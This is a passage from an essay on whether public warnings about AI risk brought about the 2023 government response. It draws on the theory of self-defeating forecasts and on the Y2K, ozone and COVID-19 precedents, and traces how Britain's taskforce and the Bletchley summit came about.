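The third possibility is that the forecast was wrong, though the forecaster has an obvious motive to prefer the explanation that her warning worked. If every failed prediction of neglect can count as a warning that worked, no government action could show that the forecaster was mistaken. Anyone who claims that a prediction defeated itself should therefore have to say who believed it and what they did differently as a result.

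All three explanations can be partly true of the same event, but they imply different amounts of credit for the forecaster. If her own work or a shared worry prevented the outcome, she may still have been right that governments would have neglected the risk had nobody intervened. If the prediction was simply wrong, governments would not have neglected the risk even without that intervention.

### How a public forecast can still be right

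Some economists once thought that accurate public forecasts about society were impossible in principle. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the argument to Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that made it wrong. If the forecaster corrected for this, people would react to the corrected forecast, which would then need correcting too, and so on for ever.

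A published poll can make itself wrong by attracting voters to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied this kind of problem in a 1954 paper about prices, and Herbert Simon studied it in a paper about elections the same year. They distinguished a private forecast, which nobody reacts to, from a public one, which may change the outcome, and showed that a public forecast can take the reaction into account and still come true.

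The proof needs only a reaction function, R, which gives the real outcome for each possible forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain it with a pencil and a square. The published forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the resulting outcome runs from 0 to 1 up the side. A diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks the points where forecast and outcome are equal. R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Any line you draw between those two points must touch the diagonal unless you lift the pencil or leave the square. Each point where the line touches the diagonal is called a fixed point, and a forecast at that point comes true after publication.

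An invented example makes it concrete. Let q be the published probability that governments will neglect AI risk, and let w be the share of decision-makers who heed the forecast. Suppose the real probability of neglect is then

R(q) = 0.9 − 0.6wq

If nobody heeds the forecast, w is 0 and the probability of neglect is 0.9. The other term, the reaction, grows as the forecast gets more alarming and as more people heed it.

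Suppose that everyone takes notice, so w = 1. A forecaster who privately and correctly puts the risk of neglect at 0.9 publishes that number. Alarmed decision-makers start to act, and the real probability falls to 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36, so publishing the estimate makes it wrong. To find a number that will still be correct after publication, she has to solve q = 0.9 − 0.6q, which gives q = 0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5625. If she publishes 0.5625, people react less strongly, and the real probability is also 0.5625.

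She could also reach 0.5625 through Morgenstern's endless corrections. After seeing that publishing 0.9 leads to a real probability of 0.36, she publishes 0.36. That forecast is less alarming, so the real probability rises to 0.684. Publishing 0.684 leads to about 0.49, and publishing 0.49 leads to about 0.61. Each number is closer to 0.5625 than the one before.

The theorem doesn't depend on the corrections closing in on a fixed point like this. Buck thought it did, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had made a tempting mistake. With a different reaction function, R(q) = 1 − q, publishing 0.9 leads to 0.1 and publishing 0.1 leads back to 0.9, so the corrections go back and forth forever. But publishing 0.5 would still be exactly right, so a fixed point exists even though these corrections never reach it.

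How much any of this matters depends on w:

| Share who heed the forecast (w) | Real probability of neglect if someone publishes 0.9 | Forecast that would be exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

When only a tenth of decision-makers listen, publishing a 0.9 probability of neglect lowers the real probability to about 0.85. Kopec's definition would count that forecast as reflexive, but a warning that few people heed hardly defeats itself. If governments then do respond, the forecaster cannot plausibly claim that her warning was the main cause. Anyone predicting neglect in 2017 was probably in this position, since few officials were reading essays about AGI.

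By the summer of 2023 many more officials were listening, so w had presumably risen. But ChatGPT may also have made neglect less likely even without a published forecast, which would lower the formula's starting figure of 0.9. Either change alone could bring the chance of neglect down to 36%. If w is 1 and the starting figure is still 0.9, publishing a forecast of 0.9 has that effect. If w is 0, the forecast has no effect, but ChatGPT could have cut the starting figure itself to 0.36. We can't distinguish these two cases by looking at what governments did in 2023, for the same reason that we couldn't use it to settle the disagreement between Anna and Ben.

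### Why yes and no can both be wrong

Pundits usually say that something will or won't happen, which makes the problem worse. With w = 1, predicting that governments will neglect AI amounts to publishing a probability of 1. The real probability of neglect then drops to 0.3, so the forecast will probably be wrong. Predicting that governments will handle it amounts to publishing 0. That alarms nobody, so the probability of neglect stays at 0.9 and this forecast will probably be wrong too. If people reacted even more strongly, so that predicting neglect guaranteed action and predicting action guaranteed neglect, both forecasts would certainly be wrong.

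A forecast stated as a probability can avoid defeating itself because it can take any value between 0 and 1, including 0.5625, where the published number equals the real chance of neglect. Nobody could confirm that match from a single year, because governments would either neglect the risk that year or not.

This escape works only if the real probability changes smoothly as the forecast changes. Suppose that a single minister decides everything and acts only if the published probability of neglect is above 0.5. No forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast above 0.5 makes the real probability 0.2 and any other forecast makes it 0.9. Real governments contain many people with different thresholds, which smooths out the jump between 0.9 and 0.2, but a president who can sign an executive order alone may bring some of it back.

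Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can avoid even this problem if she may choose her forecast partly at random. In the minister's case, she could publish 0.50 three times out of seven and 0.51 the other four. Over many such forecasts, neglect would follow 90% of the time after the lower number and 20% of the time after the higher one. That comes to 50% overall, almost exactly her average forecast. This would be a strange way to advise a government, because she would be right on average while telling the minister nothing useful. She would always say about 50%, and her random choice between the two numbers would determine what he does. Perdomo similarly concludes that forecasts can match outcomes perfectly and still explain none of the variation in them. The method also needs many rounds, and governments will have few first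 encounters with advanced AI.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. So the 1954 theorem refutes the claim that public forecasts must fail, but it doesn't guarantee that a good one exists in every case.

### What the forecaster would have to know

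Knowing that a correct forecast exists helps a forecaster little if she cannot work out what it is. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe her. He doubts that forecasters could ever learn this much.

In the AI example, a wrong guess about how many decision-makers will listen can make the prediction badly wrong. Suppose a pessimist assumes that everyone will listen and publishes a probability of 0.5625, but only a tenth of them do. The real probability of neglect is then about 0.87, so she has understated it by 30 percentage points to allow for influence she did not have. If she instead assumes that hardly anyone will listen and publishes 0.85, but everyone does, the real probability is 0.39. MIRI's surprise at its reception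 in 2023 suggests that the pessimists were closer to this second mistake, underestimating their influence.

She might even get the direction of the reaction wrong. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. On hearing that no government is going to act on AI, a hermit decides that his own should, while a tracker decides that his country would be foolish to go first. The students in Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room were trackers. If most officials are like them, a public forecast of neglect makes neglect more likely, and the minus sign in the example should be a plus.

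What a forecaster needs to know depends on the mix of hermits and trackers in her audience. Palacio-Vera found that with enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster has no idea how many people believe her. People in his model revise their expectations each time they turn out wrong, which partly makes up for what she doesn't know. Among trackers, the outcome depends on her credibility. If they believe her completely, publishing a forecast can make it come true when it would have been false had she kept it private. Merton's depositors behaved this way. The same mechanism could have kept the pessimists silent about policy before 2023, if each of them stayed out of politics because they expected the others to.

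### Being right and being useful

Machine-learning researchers met the problem again when companies began to use predictions on a large scale. Perdomo and several colleagues formalized it in 2020 and called it performative prediction. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts. For example, a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip shows it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A performative prediction can also defeat itself, as when a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear and drivers fill it as a result.

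The company then retrains its model on data that the old model helped to create, much as the forecaster keeps correcting her number. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under certain mathematical assumptions, retraining settles on one model if people's behaviour does not change too much when the predictions change. No alternative can beat that model on the data it produces. They compare this to an echo chamber, where nothing one hears challenges what one already believes. Another model might have led to behaviour that was much easier to predict, but the company's data would never show it. Hardt (2026) reports in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can settle even when a model has a strong influence, if part of the target is unaffected by the model, such as the real quality of a video.

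Little of this applies directly to a one-time forecast about a handful of governments, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering is useful. A model can make fewer errors by learning what people are like or by steering them into behaving as it predicts. Anyone with an audience in government can try to do both, unlike a weather forecaster, who can only learn.

A less accurate warning about AI risk can do more to prevent neglect. With w = 1, the accurate forecast of 0.5625 leaves a 56% chance of neglect. Publishing 0.9 is wrong by 54 percentage points but cuts the chance to 36%, and publishing 1, the least accurate of the three, cuts it to 30%. A forecaster whose main aim is to get governments to act should therefore exaggerate, at least on this occasion. An ordinary scoring system would not necessarily reward her for choosing the accurate number either, as the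 title of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* indicates.

Someone reading an old prediction that governments would certainly neglect AI can't be sure whether the writer believed it or hoped that saying it would make it false. Readers at the time couldn't be sure either, and those who suspected exaggeration had a reason to take less notice. The formula treats w as fixed, but w will probably fall if a forecaster too often makes predictions to influence events rather than to state what they believe.

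## How was the question settled for earlier warnings?

When people heed a warning and the disaster does not arrive, somebody usually says there was never any danger. Researchers have tried to answer that claim in several ways. After the Year 2000 computer problem, they compared countries that had prepared a lot with countries that had prepared little. Atmospheric scientists used a physical model to work out what would have happened to the ozone layer if nobody had regulated the gases that destroy it. In March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London published forecasts of how many people COVID-19 would kill under each of several policies.

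### The Year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900 and would get the wrong answer when they compared or subtracted dates. By the late 1990s some people were predicting blackouts, lost bank records and grounded aircraft, and governments and companies were paying for repairs. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives cost estimates of $500 billion for the world and about $100 billion for the United States. Very little went wrong when the date came.

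Officials took Britain's quiet New Year as proof that the repairs had worked. In the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, the columnist Daniel Finkelstein compares them to a man selling tiger repellent on a London high street, who points out that none of his customers has been hurt. The quiet New Year could not prove Finkelstein wrong, because it would have looked the same whether the repairs had prevented serious failures or the bugs had been harmless. Testing his claim would require comparing Britain with a place that had not made the repairs.

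Before 2000, Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, wrote in *The Millennium Bug* (1999) that British firms such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing. Both groups used similar equipment, so "they could not both be right". In July 1998 he had put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at 5%, of lesser disruption at 15%, of indirect harm from business failures overseas at 60%, and of no measurable damage at 20%. He grew calmer after his university surveyed its more than 150 departments and colleges and found no bug that would have seriously disrupted its work, even if everyone had ignored it until January 2000.

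The American senators also expected the worst effects to be abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a summary of their committee's 1999 report. Comparing countries therefore tested a prediction made beforehand. Italy had a reputation as the least prepared rich country. Its official body for the problem first met in February 1999 (Quiggin 2005, *The Y2K scare*), and a British group advised travellers to stay out of Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Those countries had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools in the English-speaking world that had done nothing.

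Quiggin, an Australian economist who had argued against the panic in 1999, concluded that most of the money spent specifically on the Y2K bug was wasted. He would have repaired in advance only the few systems that could not stop even briefly and fixed the rest when they broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure". He attributes the waste to incentives. Officials who advised waiting would be blamed for any breakdown, and possibly sued, but nobody would sue them for preparing too much.

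His main opponent, Martyn Thomas, also has a stake in the matter, because he ran Deloitte's international Year 2000 services. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) lists faults that engineers caught in time, such as one at a Swedish nuclear plant, where the computers shut down the reactor when staff set the clocks forward as a test. He also lists some that they missed, such as a fault in software at nine British hospitals that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so that more than 150 of them got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The bug was clearly real, but a list of faults can't show how much damage it would have done overall if nobody had looked for it.

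The comparison with Italy is also weaker than it seems. By the figures Thomas reports, Italy spent about $97 per telephone line on the problem in 1999, about half of the roughly $195 spent by the United States. Bulgaria is a better test, since it spent only $2 per line, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations. But Bulgaria also relied less on computers, and telephone lines are a crude way to adjust for that. Sweden spent the most per line of the fifty countries on the index, at $318, which counts against Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries mounted a large response.

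Late starters also benefited from other people's work. In 1996 repairing a line of code on a company mainframe cost $1 to $2, and by the end automated tools had cut this to a few cents. Early testers had also shown that dangerous faults in equipment such as lifts and power stations were rare, so late starters did not have to search everything again. Quiggin answers that this contradicts the official story, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He adds that if waiting was so cheap, Australia should have waited too.

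That might have been good advice for Australia, but it could not have worked for every country at once, because somebody had to write the tools and test the lifts. Italy's quiet New Year shows how much a country could save by starting late in a world that had mostly heeded the warning, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if nobody had raised the alarm.

Some failures may also have gone unreported. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially declared no incidents although reliable news services had reported many. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people overseas had simply been embarrassed, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But unreported failures help Quiggin's argument at least as much as they hurt it, because a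 company that can repair a fault before its customers notice has fixed on failure, and the fault was no catastrophe.

On balance, the comparison showed that the people who forecast collapse in unprepared countries were wrong, and the committee found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". Even Thomas accepts that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell things and partly to get others to act. How bad things would have been without any warnings is still unknown, because every country had been warned. Neither the Australian nor the American government published a proper study of whether the money had been well spent. Quiggin observed in *Y2K*, twenty-five years after the event, that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

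### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies held off regulation for about ten years, according to the newsletter The Option Space. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. Under it, they have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

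Nobody could test the ozone warning by comparing countries. The whole world shares one ozone layer, so a country that ignored the treaty would still have benefited from other countries' compliance.

In a 2009 paper, Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and his colleagues simulated what would have happened to the ozone layer if nobody had regulated CFCs. Their model included how the atmosphere's chemistry, heat and winds affect one another. This matters because losing ozone cools the upper atmosphere, which can speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances would have grown by 3% a year, and compared the result with a simulation of the regulated world.

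In the unregulated world, which the researchers called "the world avoided", 17% of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2020, and 67% by 2065. Severe polar losses lasted all year instead of returning each spring. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled during summer in the northern middle latitudes.

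There is good reason to trust the physical part of this, because scientists can check such a model against measurements of the real atmosphere, and the same chemistry would have applied whatever governments did. But the 3% growth rate is a guess about how people would have behaved. It implies that production in 2065 would have been about twelve times what it was in 1980, with no company or country cutting back as skin cancers multiplied. If some had cut back, the collapse would have come later or been milder.

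The simulation also shows only what would have happened to the ozone layer without regulation, not whether governments would have regulated without Molina and Rowland. Scientists might have found the hole in 1985 anyway. But The Option Space argues that the discovery led to a treaty so quickly because the United Nations Environment Programme had already built a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had already developed profitable substitutes. The early warning probably deserves some credit for this groundwork, but a model of the atmosphere can't measure how much. The dispute over AI warnings is about this same step from warning to government action.

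### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College published Report 9 on COVID-19. They had simulated the virus spreading through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. They projected that if neither the government nor the public responded, 81% of people would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain. They described this case as unlikely.

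They also projected the effects of what they called mitigation, in which people with symptoms would isolate, their households would quarantine, and those over 70 would reduce their contacts. This would roughly halve deaths, to about 250,000, but hospitals would still need at least eight times as many beds as they could provide even with emergency measures. The team therefore recommended stricter measures to suppress the epidemic. The British government ordered a lockdown a week later.

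The forecast of 510,000 deaths was conditional on nobody reacting. Britain recorded more than 150,000 deaths over the next two years, and some critics said this showed the forecast had failed. But people did react, so the death toll neither refutes the forecast nor makes it self-defeating.

A more serious objection is that the projection of 510,000 deaths assumed people would not change their behaviour, which was never realistic. Frightened people stay at home without being told to, and many in Britain were already doing so before the lockdown. Subtracting the real death toll from 510,000 therefore overstates how many deaths the lockdown prevented. A fair estimate would require a projection in which people took precautions without government orders, and Report 9 did not include one.

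Defenders of the forecast can at least check the figures behind it. The team assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die. If 81% of a population of about 65 million were infected, roughly 475,000 people would die, which is close to the published figure. Later estimates of the fatality rate in Britain's first wave were similar. The 81% is much more doubtful, because it depends on people carrying on as normal.

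Critics often use Sweden, which never ordered a general lockdown, as their comparison. In April 2020 researchers adapted the Imperial approach to Sweden and projected tens of thousands of deaths by the summer, but fewer than 6,000 Swedes had died by 1 July. However, Sweden had banned large gatherings and moved older pupils to remote lessons, and many Swedes had chosen to stay at home. Like Italy in 1999, Sweden had acted, though less than its neighbours. It also had many times more deaths per head than Norway.

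Another Imperial team tried to measure the benefit directly. In June 2020 Seth Flaxman and his colleagues estimated that government measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries by early May. Critics called this estimate circular, with some justification. The model made almost no allowance for people becoming careful on their own, so nearly all of the fall in infections was attributed to government measures.

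The projections for strict suppression came closest to a fair test, since Britain did something similar, and they were too optimistic. The Imperial team had projected some tens of thousands of deaths at most over two years under the strictest combination of measures. The test is imperfect, though, because Britain lifted and reimposed its rules on a different pattern from the model's, and vaccines arrived in December 2020.

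### What AI policy offers

Measuring a warning's effect by comparing places requires similar places, some of which missed the warning. No important government missed the AI warnings of 2023. The pause letter was public, and ChatGPT made news even in countries where OpenAI did not offer it, such as China. Warnings also spread between countries more easily than software repairs, so a government that heard no campaigners at home could still copy one that had. Comparing the same law before and after the warning doesn't isolate its effect either. European legislators toughened the AI Act between 2021 and 2023, but ChatGPT and the pause letter both appeared in that period, so their effects are hard to separate.

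A model of what would have happened otherwise needs rules that would still have applied. Chemistry provides such rules for ozone, but nobody has comparable rules for how ministers behave. The earlier formula for the probability of neglect serves the same purpose as Newman's model, but its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how many decision-makers heed a forecast.

Stating conditions in advance is much easier, since the forecaster only has to write them down. Few of the pessimists did so clearly before 2023. But Soares and Hobbhahn both assumed that people would campaign, and people did, so we can fairly compare their forecasts with what governments then did, much as we can with Imperial's projections for suppression. A forecast of neglect that depended on nobody pressing governments can't be tested this way, because people did press them. Imperial's 510,000 figure can't be tested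 for the same reason, since its condition wasn't met either.

For AI policy, there are therefore only a few partly stated conditions, no clean comparison group and no trusted model. Finding out whether the warnings made the difference requires tracing which officials heard them, who brought the warnings to them, and what the officials changed as a result. A historian would do the same for the years between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol.

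## Did public warnings bring about the response of 2023?

If public warnings caused the 2023 response, they must have changed what people believed about AI, reached officials, and led those officials to act. Researchers have tested the first step by experiment. Britain is the best case for the other two, because its government changed course within a few months and several people close to the events have since described them.

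### What warnings do to readers

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of the subject, measured how news items about AI risk affected people's views. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis asked 500 American and Dutch participants to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, in order of likelihood, and to estimate the probability that AI would cause it. Each participant then read one article or watched one video and answered again. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher, and the share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

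The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items, including Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. Of the fifty people who read it, 48% added AI or moved it higher. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 11 percentage points, the largest rise for any of the seven items. Their concern rose by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the same as among readers of another *TIME* article, whose estimates had risen by only about 4 percentage points. Yudkowsky's article seems to have raised estimates of the danger much more than the other article did without causing more worry, though fifty readers for each are too few to be sure.

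These experiments had no control group. People who have just read about AI and extinction tend to mention AI when asked about extinction, whether or not the article convinced them. The main measure counted rises and ignored falls, so careless answers would have produced some apparent successes by chance. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published a better test in 2025. They randomly assigned 10,800 people to see different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, without reducing their concern about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation. So warnings change what people say they believe, at least briefly.

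Frightened people are more likely to act if they know what to do. In 1965 the psychologist Howard Leventhal and two colleagues gave Yale students a booklet about tetanus, in a mild or a gruesome version. The gruesome version scared them more but did not get more of them vaccinated. Some students also received a campus map showing the clinic and a request to plan a time to go. About 28% of these students got the injection, compared with 3% of those who had only the booklet. None of the students who received the map and the request without a frightening booklet went to the clinic.

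Later researchers have disagreed about warnings that offer no remedy. In a 2000 review, Kim Witte and Mike Allen concluded that such warnings tend to make people defensive. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, who pooled results from 127 papers in 2015, found that a remedy made frightening messages more effective, but messages without one still had some effect and did not backfire. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper about how to talk to the public about AI risk, is closer to Witte and Allen's view. It argues that people avoid messages that remind them of death and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

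Most of this research is about health, where one person can carry out the remedy. Neither an ordinary reader of Yudkowsky's article nor a prime minister could impose a worldwide moratorium, but a prime minister could pay for a team to test AI models or invite other leaders to a summit. If the research carries over to politicians, a warning should have worked best on them when it came with a modest request. A prediction that governments will fail anyway implies that the remedy won't come, which should make its audience less likely to act.

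There is little sign that public opinion forced governments to act in 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts the share of Americans who list AI, without prompting, among the likeliest causes of extinction at 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 34% only in 2026. The rise from 12% to 15% covers the year of the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and with about 300 people in a survey, it could be chance. The Observatory thought that news coverage of ChatGPT might explain the earlier rise. If warnings moved governments in 2023, they probably did so by reaching officials or the people officials listened to, well before most voters had thought about the risk.

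### How Britain changed course

The British government had acknowledged the danger more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Its National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, includes a sentence saying that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. But the government had not set up any institution to deal with that risk.

The UK Government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, the same day as Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. The white paper proposed that existing regulators apply a few general principles, at first without new law, and endorsed an official review's warning that rushing to regulate AI could stifle innovation. It mentioned existential risk as something for a new central unit to monitor. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge were pleased that the unit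 would cover "high impact but low probability" risks, including those from AGI.

In April ministers gave £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to help Britain build and use large AI models safely. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The joint statement, in *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed, but also includes the companies' promise to help the taskforce improve public services. A week later, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch".

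Sunak announced the summit in early June. In its first progress report, in September, the government's AI taskforce renamed itself the Frontier AI Taskforce because of the risks from the most advanced models. It argued that a neutral body should test these models so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". By November it had become the AI Safety Institute. Over about six months, a project that began largely as industrial policy became mainly about safety, while the government remained reluctant to legislate.

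Much of what outsiders know about who talked to Sunak comes from *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), which draws on interviews with dozens of officials, advisers and technologists, most of them anonymous. A central figure is Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser who had worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley. He told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. Early in 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of his own voice. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI was an existential threat.

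Hinton took his concerns to Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister. According to someone who was in the room, Hinton was most worried about persuasion. He said Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol just by tweeting, and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter might get people to do.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) adds an account of the meeting on 24 May, in which Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said he wanted to know why the three men had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety did not publish that declaration until 30 May, so his question does not show that a public warning had reached him. Sunak may have heard about the declaration in advance, since the signatures had to be collected first, or the two sources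 may have merged two memories. In either case, the government's statement proves that existential risk was on the agenda before the declaration became public, so its publication cannot have put it there.

The declaration did give Sunak something to cite. At a technology conference in June, he told the audience that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". When he announced the AI Safety Institute in October, he read out the extinction statement in full, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over it. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar writing for the blog Inforrm, thought that claims about an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as panicking when Sunak announced the summit.

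There is therefore good evidence that the prime minister heard the warnings. The evidence that he acted because of them is weaker, because politicians also quote experts to justify what they already want to do. But he had no obvious need to talk about extinction. A government that wanted only to attract AI companies could have held a conference about growth, which Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, would apparently have preferred. A former official told Dunn that Clegg complained the focus on safety was "putting people off AI".

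Most of the warnings in these accounts were also private. Altman, Hassabis and Hinton could meet ministers without first making a public appeal. The public letters may have made it respectable for a prime minister to talk about extinction, but the documented conversations mostly involved insiders whom officials already had reason to trust.

### The advisers

In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* arguing that companies were racing towards "God-like AI" and should slow down. His case is the clearest example of someone moving from public warning to public office. The essay may not have got him the job, since he was already well known in British technology circles, but the government evidently didn't consider his alarm disqualifying.

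By September he had an advisory board, and techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists its members. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was also Sunak's representative for the summit, was vice-chair. The board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, an American researcher who had left OpenAI and ran the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. It also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and two other senior national security officials.

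Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, a hostile investigation by the campaign group The Citizens, traced the taskforce members' connections. Hassabis had invested in Clifford's company. Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from funders in the same movement. Laurie Clarke made a similar case that September in *Politico*'s "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans".

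These connections bear on whether the advisers were impartial, but they are weaker evidence of who first changed the British government's mind. The taskforce had its funding before Hogarth arrived, and Sunak had announced the summit before the board existed. The government appointed people who feared AI partly because it had already changed its mind. Their influence is easier to see afterwards, in the taskforce's new name and its emphasis on testing for dangerous capabilities.

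Other specialists used more ordinary channels. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that studies extreme risks, responded to the white paper's public consultation. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* pointed out that concern about "societal-scale risks" had grown since March. Meanwhile, American fellows and think tanks were making their own efforts in Washington.

### Companies, countries and Brussels

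If company heads persuaded Sunak, he may have been responding to lobbying. Byline Times argued that big technology firms gain from talk of doom because it distracts people from the harm the firms already do and helps the firms keep out new competitors. Company staff did help to write proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper on managing the risks of the most capable models, had authors from OpenAI and Microsoft as well as from CSER and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, notes that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision.

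Lobbying explains well why the British measures were mild. In the negotiations after the May meeting, officials asked the companies for their model weights, and they refused. According to TIME, officials later conceded that asking had been a mistake and thought that keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them. The government ended up with access on terms the companies could accept.

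Lobbying is less convincing as an explanation of why anyone mentioned extinction. The companies disagreed among themselves, as Clegg's complaint shows. Altman had also called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in a 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed and had anything to protect from regulation. The same post recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. At least in Altman's case, a public warning had reached him eight years before he lobbied the prime minister. Treating Bostrom's warning and Altman's lobbying as rival causes would overlook that they were part of the same causal chain.

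National ambition was another motive. Britain had left the European Union and owned none of the leading AI companies, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Dunn argues that this left Sunak little choice but to present Britain as a convener. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged in its assessment of the summit that Sunak was thinking partly of his legacy and perhaps also of a future job. He has since taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. These motives help explain why Britain wanted to host a summit before anyone else did, but they would have applied equally to a summit on AI in medicine, so they don't explain why this one was about safety.

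The European Union's rules had the least to do with the alarm of 2023. The Commission's 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested a provision on general-purpose systems. France expanded it in 2022, and on 6 December the member states agreed on a position that included such systems. They agreed six days after ChatGPT appeared, too soon for anyone to have drafted the position in response, and almost four months before the pause letter.

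But the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, had been urging European legislators to cover general-purpose AI since 2021. Its arguments then were mostly about who should be responsible when a company builds a product on someone else's model, so this was ordinary lobbying, although the group also feared that AI could cause human extinction. Legislators were therefore already considering general-purpose AI before ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, which probably influenced the stricter rules that negotiators later added for the most powerful models.

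### The argument from timing

Barnett, who thought that the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's case against sleepwalking, attributed the response mainly to advances in language models rather than to any special push by effective altruists. He saw the timing as strong evidence for this, because the letters, hearings, summit and executive order all came soon after language models made impressive progress, even though AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. In a reply to a reader, he added that he would expect governments to regulate a frightening new technology by default, although not necessarily well.

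The release of ChatGPT seems a more likely cause of the 2023 response than the years of warnings before it. Bostrom's book had been in print since 2014, and MIRI was older still, yet no government had held a summit on AI risk before ChatGPT came out. The summary of a Ditchley Foundation conference for policymakers in February 2023, a month before the pause letter, describes AI bursting into the consciousness of wider society because of ChatGPT, and genuine alarm following.

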